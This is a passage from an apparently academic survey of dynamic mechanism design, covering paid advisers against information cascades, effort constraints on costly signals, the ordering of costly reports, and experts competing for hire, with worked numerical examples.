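Lotteries can also earn much more than separate sales. In another of their examples, the customer's value for the first item is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on up to, say, 1,024. Her value for the second follows the same pattern but goes much higher, and averages 1,024. The best separate prices earn less than 2 a day. The seller can instead sell her the first item at whatever value she reports for it, and give her the second for free with probability equal to that price divided by 1,024. This chance is worth exactly what she pays, so she has no reason to lie, and the seller earns 10 on average. The example is extreme, since the second item's value must be able to reach 2^1,024, but it shows that solving each day separately can fall far short of the best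 result.

Finding the best mechanism over a long horizon is hard even when the mechanism can use lotteries. Zhang and Conitzer's program has an unknown for every history, so its size grows exponentially with the length of the horizon. If each year the research group can make one of two reports and the company can choose one of two responses, there are 4^5 = 1,024 histories after five years and about 1.1 trillion after twenty. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm, however it describes the mechanism, can guarantee the designer more than seven eighths of the best possible payoff when the horizon is long.

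The problem is much easier to solve if the agent cares only about the current period, or if a different agent reports in each one. Zhang and Conitzer show that the best rule then depends only on the date, the previous state, the previous action and the current report. Their algorithm works backward from the last period. In each period, it solves a one-period mechanism for each combination of previous state and action, adding the value of later periods to the designer's payoffs. Over twenty years with two states and two actions, it solves at most 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 one-period mechanisms.

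The consultant also meets a different client each time, but this shortcut does not help him. Zhang and Conitzer require honesty to be optimal at every history, so they do not have to track what agents believe about hidden reports. The consultant hides reports to relax his constraints, but this requires a much larger state.

A designer cannot safely simplify further by ignoring past reports. Zhang and Conitzer prove that *memoryless* mechanisms, which depend only on the date and the current report, can earn an arbitrarily small fraction of the best payoff, though the manager with the machine lost only a ninth of the total by ignoring the first day's report.

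They also tested their algorithms on randomly generated environments without payments, averaging ten runs for each setting. With two states, two actions and directly opposed interests, a designer who ignored the agent's incentives got about 75 per cent of what she would have got if the agent always told the truth. A designer who used the optimal mechanism got about 95 per cent. With many more states and actions, the share fell to below 20 per cent for the designer who ignored incentives and about 70 per cent for the one who used the optimal mechanism.

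Other results depend on how the analyst describes the problem. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* gives an efficient algorithm for mediators who remember every message, and attributes the difficulty of several related problems to mediators who forget. This is consistent with Zhang and Conitzer's hardness result, because the algorithm is efficient relative to the size of the full game tree, which grows exponentially with the number of turns. *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) points out that fast algorithms for game trees do not directly carry over to models based on Markov decision processes.

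A designer who cannot compute the best mechanism can have a computer search a more limited family. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) applies this approach to a family that generalises the Groves mechanisms. Such searches have sometimes found the best mechanisms known for one-period problems, but researchers have used them relatively little in dynamic ones.

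### The procedure

1. Write down who moves when, what each agent sees and when she can refuse to join.
2. Choose the state. It should be the smallest summary of the past that still determines later payoffs, beliefs and promises. Check that the current state, the current rule and whatever happens during the turn are enough to calculate the next state.
3. Start with the last agent. For each possible state, work out her best final action after an honest report, after each false report and after staying out.
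4. Use these values to write her truth-telling constraints, and discard every rule that violates one.
5. For each remaining rule, find the largest fee at which she will still join.
6. Choose the rule that earns the most, and record its value for that state.
7. Move back one agent and repeat steps 3 to 6, adding to each rule's fee the average value of the states it may lead to. If the agent will return later, include her promised utility in her payoffs and add the promise-keeping constraint.
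8. When the first agent's turn is solved, start from the known initial state and apply the chosen rules forward, updating beliefs after each turn. Check every constraint again using the beliefs that result.

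## A worked example with five buyers and a paid adviser

With five clients, the consultant's problem is small enough to work through by hand if he follows a fixed rule instead of searching for the best one. Wei and Anastasopoulos propose such a rule for an adviser who serves a queue of potential buyers.

As before, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a right decision is worth 1 to a buyer. Each buyer decides whether to join before she sees her signal. If she joins, she reports her signal privately to the adviser and follows the adviser's recommendation, because she would face a large penalty if she didn't. Everyone sees who joins and who buys.

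Each signal is wrong with probability p, independently of the others. Suppose p is 0.3, so each signal is right 70 per cent of the time. A positive signal then multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a negative signal divides them by the same factor.

### How buyers stop learning without an adviser

Without an adviser, buyer 1 buys if her signal is positive. If buyer 2 then gets a negative signal, the two signals cancel out and she is indifferent. Wei and Anastasopoulos assume she follows her own signal, so the first two actions reveal the first two signals.

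If buyers 1 and 2 both buy, the odds that the product is good are (7/3)² = 49/9, a probability of 49/58, or 0.845. If buyer 3 then gets a negative signal, the odds fall to 7/3 and the probability to 0.7, so she still buys. Since she would buy whatever her signal, buyer 4 learns nothing from her purchase. Buyers 4 and 5 are therefore in the same position as buyer 3.

This is an *information cascade*, in which a person's best action no longer depends on her own signal. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the example of a paper that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows about the rejections is more likely to reject it too, whatever its quality.

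The cascade never ends in this model, even if it is wrong, because later buyers know no more about the product than the third did. After two positive signals the product is bad with probability 9/58, or 15.5 per cent, and in that case every later buyer makes the same mistake.

Cascades also start early. The first two signals agree 58 per cent of the time, and if they disagree, the next two buyers start afresh. On average, about 3.4 buyers act on their own signals before a cascade begins. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the order of the signals can decide the outcome. If two positive signals come before two negative ones, everyone from the third buyer on buys, whereas nobody from the third buyer on does if the order is reversed.

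In the 1992 paper, indifferent people toss a coin instead of following their own signals. Some cascades then start on weaker evidence, and the chance of ending up in the correct cascade falls from 84.5 to about 75 per cent. Wei and Anastasopoulos leave out the coin toss, which makes the market without an adviser look better and the adviser's contribution look smaller.

Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast this outcome with the case where people can see earlier signals as well as earlier actions. Every signal then adds to what everyone knows, and a long enough run of negative signals stops people buying. An adviser who collects confidential reports can use this knowledge without publishing it.

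### The "no switch if indifferent" rule

As long as a buyer would still act on her own signal without advice, the adviser tells her to follow it. He cannot charge for this advice because it doesn't change what she does.

Once the public record would start a cascade, the adviser compares the numbers of positive and negative reports, including the one he has just received. He recommends buying if there are more positive reports and not buying if there are more negative ones. If the numbers are equal, he repeats his previous recommendation. Wei and Anastasopoulos call this rule "no switch if indifference".

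After two positive signals, buyer 3's report brings the count to 3 or 1, so the adviser tells her to buy either way. Buyer 4's report brings it to 4, 2 or 0. At 4 or 2 he recommends buying, and at 0 he repeats his last recommendation, which was to buy. Buyers 3 and 4 would have bought without him, so neither will pay a fee.

How the adviser breaks ties affects his income. Suppose he told buyer 4 not to buy when the count was zero. She would be right half the time whether she bought or not. But if she didn't buy, buyer 5 would infer that signals 3 and 4 were both negative. If she did, buyer 5 would know that at least one of them was positive, which is enough for buyer 5 to buy whatever her own signal. Either way, buyer 5 would have all the information she needed without paying. By repeating "buy", the adviser keeps this information private and can sell it to buyer 5.

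### What buyer 5 will pay

Buyer 5 has seen four purchases, but she knows the last two would have happened whatever signals buyers 3 and 4 received, so she still believes the product is good with probability 0.845. If she stays out of the mechanism, she will buy even after a negative signal, and she will be right with probability 0.845.

The adviser knows the signals of buyers 3 and 4. The table shows their possible signals and his recommendations if buyer 5 reports a negative signal.

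| Signals 3 and 4 | Probability | Chance the product is good | Chance after a negative signal 5 | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 0.428 | 0.967 | 0.927 | Buy |
| One of each | 0.420 | 0.845 | 0.700 | Buy |
| Both negative | 0.152 | 0.500 | 0.300 | Do not buy |

If buyer 5 reports a positive signal, the count is at least 1 and he always recommends buying. So the advice changes her decision only when signals 3, 4 and 5 are all negative. Her largest acceptable fee follows in four steps:

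1. The product is bad with probability 9/58 = 0.155. A bad product produces three negative signals with probability 0.7³ = 0.343. Both happen with probability 0.155 × 0.343 = 0.0532, and the advice then saves her from a mistake.
2. The product is good with probability 49/58 = 0.845. A good product produces three negative signals with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. Both happen with probability 0.845 × 0.027 = 0.0228, and the advice then makes her miss a good product.
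3. Joining therefore raises her chance of being right by 0.0532 − 0.0228 = 0.0304, from 0.845 to 0.875.
4. Being right is worth 1, so she will pay at most 0.0304. At that fee her participation constraint binds.

If being right is worth $100 to her, the fee is about $3. The fee is small because the adviser recommends against buying only 7.6 per cent of the time, and even then he is right only 70 per cent of the time.

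### Why buyer 5 tells the truth

Her report changes the advice only if signals 3 and 4 were both negative. The first four signals then cancel out, so the advice depends only on her report. It is right with probability 0.7 if she reports her signal honestly and 0.3 if she lies. Honesty is therefore worth 0.4 times the probability that she is pivotal.

That probability depends on her signal. After a negative signal, she thinks the product is good with probability 0.7. Signals 3 and 4 are both negative with probability 0.3² = 0.09 if the product is good and 0.7² = 0.49 if it is bad. She is therefore pivotal with probability 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and honesty is worth 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084.

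After a positive signal, she thinks the product is good with probability 0.927. The same calculation gives 0.927 × 0.09 + 0.073 × 0.49 = 0.119, so honesty is worth 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.048.

| Buyer 5's signal | Chance of being right if honest | Chance if she lies | Gain from honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.784 | 0.700 | 0.084 |
| Positive | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.048 |

Both truth-telling constraints hold strictly. The fee comes from her gain from honesty after a negative signal. If she falsely reports a positive signal, the adviser always tells her to buy, which she would have done without him, so she loses the whole benefit of the advice she paid for. Negative signals arrive with probability 21/58, or 0.362, so her expected gain is 0.362 × 0.084 = 0.0304, as before.

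The penalty for disobedience matters when buyer 5 has a positive signal. Without it, she could falsely report a negative signal, ignore the advice and buy anyway. She would be right with probability 0.927, the same as if she were honest. She would gain nothing from the lie but would have no reason to avoid it, and it would make the adviser's count wrong for later buyers. If she reports honestly, she needs no penalty to make her follow the advice, because the recommended action is always her own best choice.

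### If buyer 5 could join after seeing her signal

Buyer 5 agrees to the fee before she knows her signal. If she could decide after seeing it, a positive signal would make the advice worthless to her, because she would know that the adviser would say "buy". A negative signal would make it worth 0.084. An adviser who wanted her to join in both cases could not charge a fee.

The adviser could instead charge 0.084 and serve her only after a negative signal, which would earn him the same 0.0304 on average. But then whether she joined would reveal her signal to everyone, however carefully he protected her report. If she bought, buyer 6 would think the product good with probability 0.806 if she had joined and 0.927 if she had stayed out. Under the original timing, buyer 6 cannot tell these cases apart and puts the probability at 0.890.

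Paying for information after seeing a signal does not always reveal which way the signal points. In *Who Enters the Record?*, Kovalenko and Lukyanov (2026) study people who see their signals and then decide whether to pay for a record of earlier customers' decisions. If the record starts with one recommendation that is right 80 per cent of the time, and access costs 0.05, only people whose own signals are right less than 75 per cent of the time will pay. Paying shows that a person's signal is weak, but not whether it is positive or negative, because she does not know which way the record leans until she pays. Buyer 5, by contrast, has already seen four purchases, so she knows that the advice can help her only if her own signal is negative.

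Selling access to a recommendation can itself stop people from learning. In Kovalenko and Lukyanov's example, everyone who pays has too weak a signal to overrule the recommendation, so they all copy it. People with stronger signals stay out, and their decisions never enter the record. The record remains right 80 per cent of the time, however many customers pay.

### Reports from buyers who have nothing at stake

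Buyers 3 and 4 get the same recommendation whatever they report, so their truth-telling constraints bind after either signal. In the 2022 version of their work, Wei and Anastasopoulos justify assuming that indifferent buyers are honest on the grounds that the mechanism benefits buyers as a group.

Buyer 5's fee is the adviser's first possible income, and it depends on this assumption because buyers 3 and 4 have no reason to report their signals correctly. If each of them lies one time in ten, regardless of their signals, buyer 5's gain from the advice falls from 0.0304 to 0.018. If each lies about 24 per cent of the time, her gain falls to zero. If buyer 4 always reports a positive signal to avoid the effort of thinking, the adviser never tells buyer 5 not to buy, so his advice is worthless to her.

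Kovalenko and Lukyanov propose a remedy for a similar problem in their own model. Each customer commits to a preliminary choice before she sees the record and makes a revised choice afterwards, and a lottery decides which one takes effect. If the preliminary choice takes effect one time in ten, a customer whose signal is right 70 per cent of the time gains 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04 by basing that choice on her signal. They prove that, under stated conditions on the fee, a record of both choices eventually reveals the truth. However, customers sometimes have to act on the less informed choice, which also lowers what they will pay for access.

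The adviser cannot copy this remedy, because buyers 3 and 4 have seen the earlier purchases. Buyer 3 thinks the product is probably good even after a negative signal, so she would report a positive signal if her report might determine whether she bought.

### Who gains further down the queue

If buyer 5 does not buy, everyone can infer that signals 3, 4 and 5 were all negative. The count is then −1, and the product is good with probability 0.3. Buyer 6 follows her own signal, pays nothing and is right 70 per cent of the time. Without the adviser, she would have joined the cascade, bought the product and been right only 30 per cent of the time.

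Buyer 5 refuses to buy with probability 0.076, so buyer 6 gains 0.076 × 0.4 = 0.0304 on average. She gains as much as buyer 5 paid for, without paying for it.

If buyer 5 buys, others learn that the last three signals were not all negative, and the probability that the product is good rises from 0.845 to 0.890. The adviser will tell buyer 6 to buy regardless of her report, because the count is at least 1 before her turn and her report can at worst bring it to zero. She therefore pays nothing. Buyer 7's report, like buyer 5's, could change the adviser's recommendation, but the probability that the count is zero before her turn is only 0.104, compared with 0.152 for buyer 5. Buyer 7's fee is 0.0207.

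Wei and Anastasopoulos prove four results about the rule for every p between 0 and 1/2:

- It satisfies the truth-telling and participation constraints, and no fee is ever negative.
- On average, no buyer is worse off than she would be without the adviser, even after paying her fee.
- Buyers as a group are strictly better off after fees.
- The adviser's expected revenue is strictly positive.

The second result holds because the public record with an adviser contains everything it would contain without one, and sometimes more. A buyer who stays out is therefore at least as well off as she would have been with no adviser, and the participation constraint ensures that joining is at least as good as staying out. The sequence of two positive and three negative signals proves the third result, because buyer 6 then gains without paying. The first four signals of that sequence prove the last result,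 because they lead to buyer 5's fee.

Since no fee is negative, the adviser never has to pay anyone to join. Wei and Anastasopoulos suggest that a government that wants to improve buyers' decisions could use the rule to recruit a private company to run the service.

### How large the gains are

Wei and Anastasopoulos calculate the total gains for an endless queue with a discount factor of 0.9, so that each buyer counts for 10 per cent less than the one before her. They measure welfare by the buyers' discounted chances of being right. The largest percentage gain comes at about p = 0.37:

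| Result at p = 0.37 | Percentage of welfare without an adviser |
|---|---|
| Rise in welfare before fees | 7.60 |
| Rise in welfare after fees | 7.02 |
| Adviser's profit | 0.58 |

Before fees, the average buyer's chance of being right rises from about 70.9 to 76.3 per cent. Buyers keep 92 per cent of the gain. The adviser gets little of it because he can charge only for information that a buyer cannot infer from the public record, and his recommendations gradually add to that record.

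No other way of sharing these signals could increase welfare before fees by more, because under the rule each buyer is right as often as she would be if she could see every earlier signal. The gain is smaller when signals are very accurate, because buyers need little help, and when signals are nearly useless, because the adviser learns slowly. At p = 0.3, Wei and Anastasopoulos's formulas give a rise of 6.3 per cent.

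The discount factor has a much larger effect. A cascade harms buyers far down the queue the most, and a factor of 0.9 gives the twentieth buyer only 14 per cent of the first buyer's weight. With a factor of 0.99, the same formulas give a gain before fees of about 28 per cent at p = 0.37. As the factor approaches 1, the gain approaches 34 per cent, because late buyers are almost always right with the adviser and only about 74 per cent of them are right without him.

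The adviser could also earn more without making buyers' decisions less accurate. Under Wei and Anastasopoulos's 2022 rule, once the first cascade would have begun, he never again tells buyers to follow their own signals. Welfare before fees again rises by 7.60 per cent, but his profit is 0.76 per cent and the buyers gain 6.84 per cent after fees.

In the five-buyer example, if buyer 5 does not buy, the adviser using the 2022 rule tells buyer 6 not to buy either, whatever she reports. She is right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if she followed her own signal, but her action does not reveal that signal, so the adviser can charge buyer 7 a fee of 0.084. Under the later rule, buyer 6's action reveals her signal and buyer 7 pays nothing. Neither rule is necessarily the most profitable.

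All these figures are calculated from the model. Wei and Anastasopoulos did not test the mechanism on people or compare it with market data. They assume that everyone knows p, that all signals are equally accurate and that buyers draw correct inferences from long sequences of purchases. Buyers also never learn from earlier customers how good the product was, so there are no reviews to end a bad cascade. The adviser must keep every report secret, follow his announced rule and be able to punish disobedience.

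The model also assumes that every buyer gets her signal for free. Buyers 3 and 4 would not pay even a small amount for theirs, since the adviser will tell them to buy no matter what they report.

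## When agents must pay to learn their signals

Buyer 2 would not pay for her signal either. If she copies buyer 1, she is right 70 per cent of the time, and her own signal would not improve on that. Later buyers can copy too, so even a tiny cost would stop all learning after the first buyer. A designer who needs signals that take time or money to get must account for agents who can skip the work and make up a report.

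### The effort constraint

The designer usually cannot see whether an agent has done the work. An *effort constraint* requires that learning the signal and reporting it honestly give her at least as high a payoff as any report she could send without learning it. If learning costs c, the constraint is

Σ p(s) Σ b(h) · u(s, h) − c ≥ Σ p(s) Σ b(h) · u(r, h) for every report r

On the right-hand side her true signal is still s, but she has not seen it, so her report r cannot depend on it.

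With two possible signals, the truth-telling constraints are redundant if each agent prefers learning her signal and reporting it honestly to making a fixed report without learning. Always reporting "good" saves the cost of learning and changes her report only when the signal is bad. If bad signals arrive half the time and learning costs 0.4, honesty after a bad signal must therefore earn her at least 0.8 more than lying for learning to be worthwhile. With three or more signals, an agent might learn and then lie after only some of them, so the designer still needs the truth-telling constraints.

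When the designer pays for effort, the effort constraint is often harder to meet than the participation constraint. Suppose a careful answer costs an agent 0.30 and is right 80 per cent of the time, while a random answer is free and right half the time. A reward of 0.375 for a right answer would cover her cost, but she will be careful only if the reward w satisfies 0.8w − 0.3 ≥ 0.5w. The reward must therefore be at least 1, which leaves her a surplus of 0.50. If the designer can also fine her, a reward of 0.50 for a right answer and a fine of 0.50 for a wrong one satisfy both constraints and leave her no surplus.

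*Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) studies a harder version, in which a principal assigns a series of prediction tasks to agents who can submit random labels. The principal wants truthful labels at the lowest total cost but does not initially know how skilled each agent is.

### The chance of being pivotal

In Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's model there are no payments, and agents work only because they care about the result. Each agent can learn one piece of information, a 0 or a 1. The right answer to a question about all the pieces together is worth 1 to each agent, and a wrong answer is worth 0.

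Suppose an agent's signal is 1 with probability q, which is at least one half, and the signals are independent. If everyone else learns and reports honestly, she gets 1 − c by doing the same. If she guesses, her best guess is 1, and it spoils the answer only if she is pivotal and her signal is really 0. With a probability π of being pivotal, guessing gives her 1 − π(1 − q). She therefore learns her signal if

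c ≤ π(1 − q)

Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2006), in *Overcoming free riding in multi-party computations*, give the example of an economics department considering a candidate with 11 papers. Each of 11 committee members reads one paper, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and the department makes an offer if most of the papers are good. A right decision is worth $1,000 to each member, and reading a paper costs her $400 worth of time, so c is 0.4.

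The first member to reply is pivotal only if the other ten papers split evenly, which happens about a quarter of the time (252/1,024). She gets about 0.875 by guessing (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5) and at most 0.6 by reading. She would read the paper only if doing so cost her no more than about $123. Rearranging the members does not help, since somebody has to go first.

The order does matter in another of their examples. Four agents want to know whether their signals are all the same. Learning is free for three of them and costs the fourth 0.4. If the designer asks the fourth agent first, or asks everyone at once, her signal affects the answer only when the other three signals match, which happens a quarter of the time. Her expected payoff is then 0.875 from guessing and 0.6 from learning.

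If the designer asks the other three agents first and they disagree, the answer is already clear, so the fourth signal isn't needed. If they agree, the fourth agent is pivotal. A guess is then worth only 0.5, so she pays to learn her signal.

### Asking the costliest agent who is willing

With more agents and a wider range of costs, the best order is less obvious. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz give an algorithm for questions whose answer depends only on how many agents give each reply, when everyone hears every reply:

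1. Calculate the probability that the next reply will be pivotal, given the replies so far and assuming that everyone is honest.
2. Find the agents who have not yet replied and whose costs are low enough that they would choose to learn.
3. Ask the one with the highest cost.
4. Repeat after each reply until the answer is clear.

Suppose a project goes ahead if at least three of four inspections pass. Each inspection passes half the time, and the inspectors' costs are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40.

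| Results so far | Chance that the next result is pivotal | Highest cost an inspector will pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/8 | 0.1875 |
| One pass | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| One failure | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| Two passes, or one of each | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Two passes and one failure | 1 | 0.50 |

The algorithm starts with the inspector whose cost is 0.15, because the two with higher costs would guess instead of inspecting. If she reports a failure, the inspector with a cost of 0.10 goes next, because she is the only one left who would inspect. If the first inspector reports a pass, the inspector with a cost of 0.20 goes next. The inspector with a cost of 0.40 always goes last, and the designer asks her only if her result will determine the outcome.

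If a designer started with the cheapest inspector and that inspector reported a failure, none of the others would pay for the next inspection, since their lowest cost is 0.15 and the limit is 0.125. The algorithm avoids this by saving low-cost agents for the points at which others would be unwilling to pay.

The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose some order works but starts with a lower-cost agent than the algorithm would choose. If we swap the two agents, the higher-cost one is willing to go first, because the algorithm considers only willing agents, and the lower-cost one takes over the other's later turns. The chance of being pivotal depends on the replies so far and not on who gave them, so the lower-cost agent is willing wherever the higher-cost one was. The new order therefore works too. The same argument applies to every later turn, so if any order works, the algorithm finds one.

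The designer can run the algorithm one reply at a time, but may want to know in advance whether it could get stuck. As in the consultant's problem, counts can replace the full record of replies. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz record only how many agents have replied and how many of them reported a 1, which leaves at most 210 cases for 20 agents. For each case in which the answer is still undetermined, they count how many agents would be willing to learn their signals.

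No suitable mechanism exists if, for some number i, a sequence of replies passes through more than i open cases in each of which at most i agents would be willing to go next. For example, if the second inspector's cost were 0.19 instead of 0.15, only the inspector with the lowest cost would be willing to go first, and only she would be willing to go second after a failure. She would have to take both turns, so no mechanism that reveals every reply could work. A computer can check for such a sequence in polynomial time.

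### Keeping replies from the agents

With the original costs, the designer can start with the cheapest inspector after all, as long as the first two work at the same time. Because neither knows the other's result, each will pay up to 0.1875. The other two can follow in order of cost.

Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2006) show that a designer who must fix the order in advance need only consider asking agents in order of increasing cost. Bahar and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Sequential-Simultaneous Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems*, let the designer ask some agents at the same time and others in turn. They find that orders fixed in advance are enough for majority questions and other questions about whether a count reaches some threshold.

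The simplest form of the revelation principle does not cover these problems, since an agent cannot reveal a signal she has not learned. The designer must also decide what to tell her before she chooses whether to learn it. Much of the 2006 analysis relies on mechanisms in which the designer tells each agent only whether the earlier replies have settled the answer.

Aricha and Smorodinsky (2013), in *Information elicitation and sequential mechanisms*, extend this work to agents whose signals need not be independent or play the same role in the decision. Their example is an oil company that employs several geologists to estimate the reserves under a tract of land. The geologists want an accurate forecast as much as the company does, but each might fabricate a study to save the cost of a real one. The company can hire them one after another and tell later geologists some of the earlier results.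 Aricha and Smorodinsky find that this can make honest studies possible that otherwise would not be, and that simple forms of communication are enough.

An agent can also learn from being asked. The inspector with a cost of 0.40 does not need to hear the other results, because she knows the designer would ask her only after two passes and a failure. If the designer always asked her and told her nothing, she would put her chance of being pivotal at 3/8 and would guess. Hiding replies weakens her reason to work here only because it mixes cases in which the designer needs her signal with cases in which the answer is already clear.

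If the designer stops asking once the answer is clear, an agent who isn't asked can't be pivotal. If the designer does ask an agent, her chance of being pivotal is therefore her overall chance divided by the probability of being asked. Suppose three agents want to know which signal most of them have, and learning her own signal costs each agent 0.28. Each is pivotal half the time. An agent who knows she is first has an expected payoff of 0.72 from learning and 0.75 from guessing, so she guesses.

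Now suppose the designer draws the order at random, tells the agents nothing and stops asking if the first two agree. Each agent is asked with probability 5/6 and, when asked, is pivotal with probability 0.5/(5/6) = 60 per cent. Guessing then yields only 0.70, so she learns her signal. The same method raises the limit for the department's 11 members from about $123 to $146, still far below $400.

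### Random order and a falling standard of proof

Gershkov and Szentes (2009), in *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition*, find that a mechanism where agents report in turn is optimal for a group whose members all want the same thing. Each member can privately pay for an imperfect signal about which of the available decisions is best. The designer asks randomly chosen members for their signals, one at a time, without telling them their place in the order or what anyone else has reported. In equilibrium, each member who is asked pays for her signal and reports it truthfully.

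Their advice seems to contradict Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's algorithm, which reveals every reply and chooses the order deliberately. The two differ mainly because the algorithm is for settings in which everyone hears the replies anyway, as on a broadcast channel. When nothing is secret, a random order cannot help, because each agent knows her exact place in it. Differences in the agents' costs then give the designer a reason to choose the order carefully.

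Gershkov and Szentes's agents are alike, so the designer gains nothing by choosing one over another. Secrecy lets the designer average the weak incentives of early agents with the stronger incentives of late ones. Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz require the right answer every time, whereas Gershkov and Szentes weigh accuracy against the cost of learning and accept some mistakes.

Gershkov and Szentes then look for the best stopping rule among *ex-post efficient* mechanisms, which always choose the decision that looks best given the reports. The designer should stop when the evidence for one decision passes a cut-off, and the cut-off should fall with each additional report. If signals are right 70 per cent of the time and the two options start out equally likely to be right, such a rule might work as follows:

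| Reports so far | Lead needed to stop | Chance that the leading option is right |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.927 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.845 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.700 |

A falling cut-off makes sense because each extra report dilutes the influence of earlier agents. This weakens incentives, and the damage grows with the number of earlier reports, while the value of one more signal depends on how uncertain the group still is.

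Restricting the group to ex-post efficient mechanisms does no harm when signals are sufficiently imprecise. When the cost of learning is low enough, however, the group can do better with a mechanism that sometimes chooses the option that looks worse. According to *Information Acquisition in Committees*, Gershkov and Szentes consider only cases in which the designer is indifferent between the two options before anyone reports. A group that already leans one way may need a different rule.

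Public information can also remove agents' reason to learn. *Optimally Dictatorial Committees* (2025) studies committees whose members vote simultaneously after a lobbyist gives them information. The amount of information that discourages a member from learning more is the same under every voting rule. The paper leaves open what happens when members vote in turn.

### Competing for a prize

Agents who want something for themselves need a different reason to learn. In *Sequential Mechanisms for Evidence Acquisition* (2023, revised August 2026), Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman consider a university with one job slot that several departments want, and no monetary transfers. A department can put in effort to find out how valuable its use of the slot would be to the university, and it can then prove that value. It cannot fake evidence, so the university has to motivate effort but does not have to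 guard against lies.

Suppose two departments are each equally likely to have a value above or below the university's threshold. The university gives the slot to the first department if its value is above the threshold. Otherwise it asks the second, which wins if its value is above the threshold. If both are below, the department with the higher value wins. A department that knows it is first wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. A department that knows it is second can infer that the first fell short, so it wins with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

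If the university tosses a coin for the order and keeps the result secret, a department that gets a request wins with probability 2/3. Both departments are then willing to pay up to two thirds of the slot's value to them, whereas a department that knew it was first would pay at most 62.5 per cent.

The university must lower its threshold as departments are added. At a cost of two thirds, it can ask an average of only 1.5 departments, however many there are. With three identical departments, it must set the threshold so that about 63 per cent of values exceed it. The university still gains from the third department, because it can ask more departments when the early values are poor.

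If departments differ only in cost, the university asks those with higher costs later, if at all, because being asked late suggests weaker competition. When the costs are similar, it still randomizes the order. Ben-Porath and colleagues concede that secrecy may be hard to maintain, since a department that knows when the process began can estimate how many others have already been asked.

### Experts who want to be hired

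A pivotal agent who cares about the decision has the strongest reason to do research, but a pivotal expert who only wants to be hired may have no reason to do it. In Shen's model, a principal with a private signal about which of two actions is right hires one expert, for a fixed fee, to carry out the action that expert recommended. Experts get nothing unless they are hired, and they bear the cost of their research either way.

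Let H be an expert's chance of getting the job if she researches and reports honestly, and L her chance if she recommends the opposite of what she finds. If she instead recommends by coin toss, her chance is the average of the two. If the job pays a fee of r, her effort constraint is therefore r(H − L)/2 ≥ c.

Suppose three experts each do research that is right 80 per cent of the time, and the principal's own signal is less accurate. The principal follows the majority and picks at random among the experts who recommended the winning action. If the principal consults all three at once, H is 0.333 and L is 0.213. With a fee of 100, each expert will do research that costs her up to 6.

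The limit rises to 7.76 when the principal instead consults the experts in a random order, tells them nothing and stops if the first two agree. An expert who hears from the principal then knows that the job is still open and that few others are likely to be competing for it. Shen proves that no mechanism can support a higher research cost if the experts and the principal agree on how accurate the principal's signal is. The proof covers mechanisms that always hire someone and never act on advice that the remaining experts could still overturn.

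The mechanism must hide each expert's place in the order. If the third expert knew she was third, she would know the first two had disagreed. Whatever she recommended would win, and she would have a 50% chance of the job, so she would skip the research.

Shen describes two effects that give experts opposing incentives. The *majority effect* encourages honesty, because an honest expert is more likely to recommend the action that the principal chooses. The *minority effect* encourages lying, because an expert who recommended the chosen action is more likely to get the job if few others recommended it.

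Suppose the principal consults five experts at once and has a strong signal in favour of action A, so that it takes two recommendations of A to confirm it and four recommendations of B to overturn it. If one of the other experts recommends A and three recommend B, the fifth expert decides the outcome. Whatever her research shows, she has a one-in-two chance of the job if she recommends A and a one-in-four chance if she recommends B. Such cases are rare enough that the majority effect outweighs them when everyone agrees about the accuracy of the principal's signal.

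Experts can have more reason to side with the principal if they think he is overconfident. Suppose three experts' research is right 60 per cent of the time, and the principal believes his own private signal is right 70 per cent of the time. He will then act on his signal if at least one expert supports it. When two experts contradict him, the third is certain to get the job if she sides with him and has a one-third chance if she joins the others.

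The less accurate the experts think the principal's signal is, the more often they expect to be in that position. Shen shows that if they think the signal is right at most 53.3 per cent of the time, no mechanism can meet the principal's requirements, however little the research costs.

With four or more experts, overconfidence can also encourage experts who are not pivotal to lie. Suppose there are four experts whose research is right 70 per cent of the time, and the principal thinks the private signal is right 90 per cent of the time. If three of the experts split two to one against the principal's signal, the principal will still follow it. Given that split, if the fourth expert thinks the signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, she believes there is a 0.54 probability that it contradicts her own finding. She then has a better chance of the job if she recommends the opposite of what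 she found.

Shen's remedy is to consult more experts. As their number grows, the share whose support the principal needs before acting on the private signal gets closer to half. A pivotal expert who joins the smaller side then has almost as many rivals as she would on the larger side, so she gains little by lying. For any given levels of accuracy, a large enough group makes honest research possible again if the research is cheap enough.

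## When the same agent reports more than once

Most of the agents discussed so far report only once. An agent who reports repeatedly has more ways to lie. She can plan several lies together, because an early report can change what she earns from a later one. For example, a traveller who says in spring that she may have to cancel gets a different ticket from one who says she is sure to go, and the ticket determines what she gains by cancelling in summer.

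### Checking one lie at a time

Suppose an agent sees one of two signals on each of ten days and reports one of the two each day. She chooses a report after each of 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,046 possible sequences of signals, so she has 2^2,046 possible plans. The designer can ignore almost all of them because of the *one-stage deviation principle*. If an agent can never gain, at any history, by lying once and reporting honestly from then on, she cannot gain from any series of lies.

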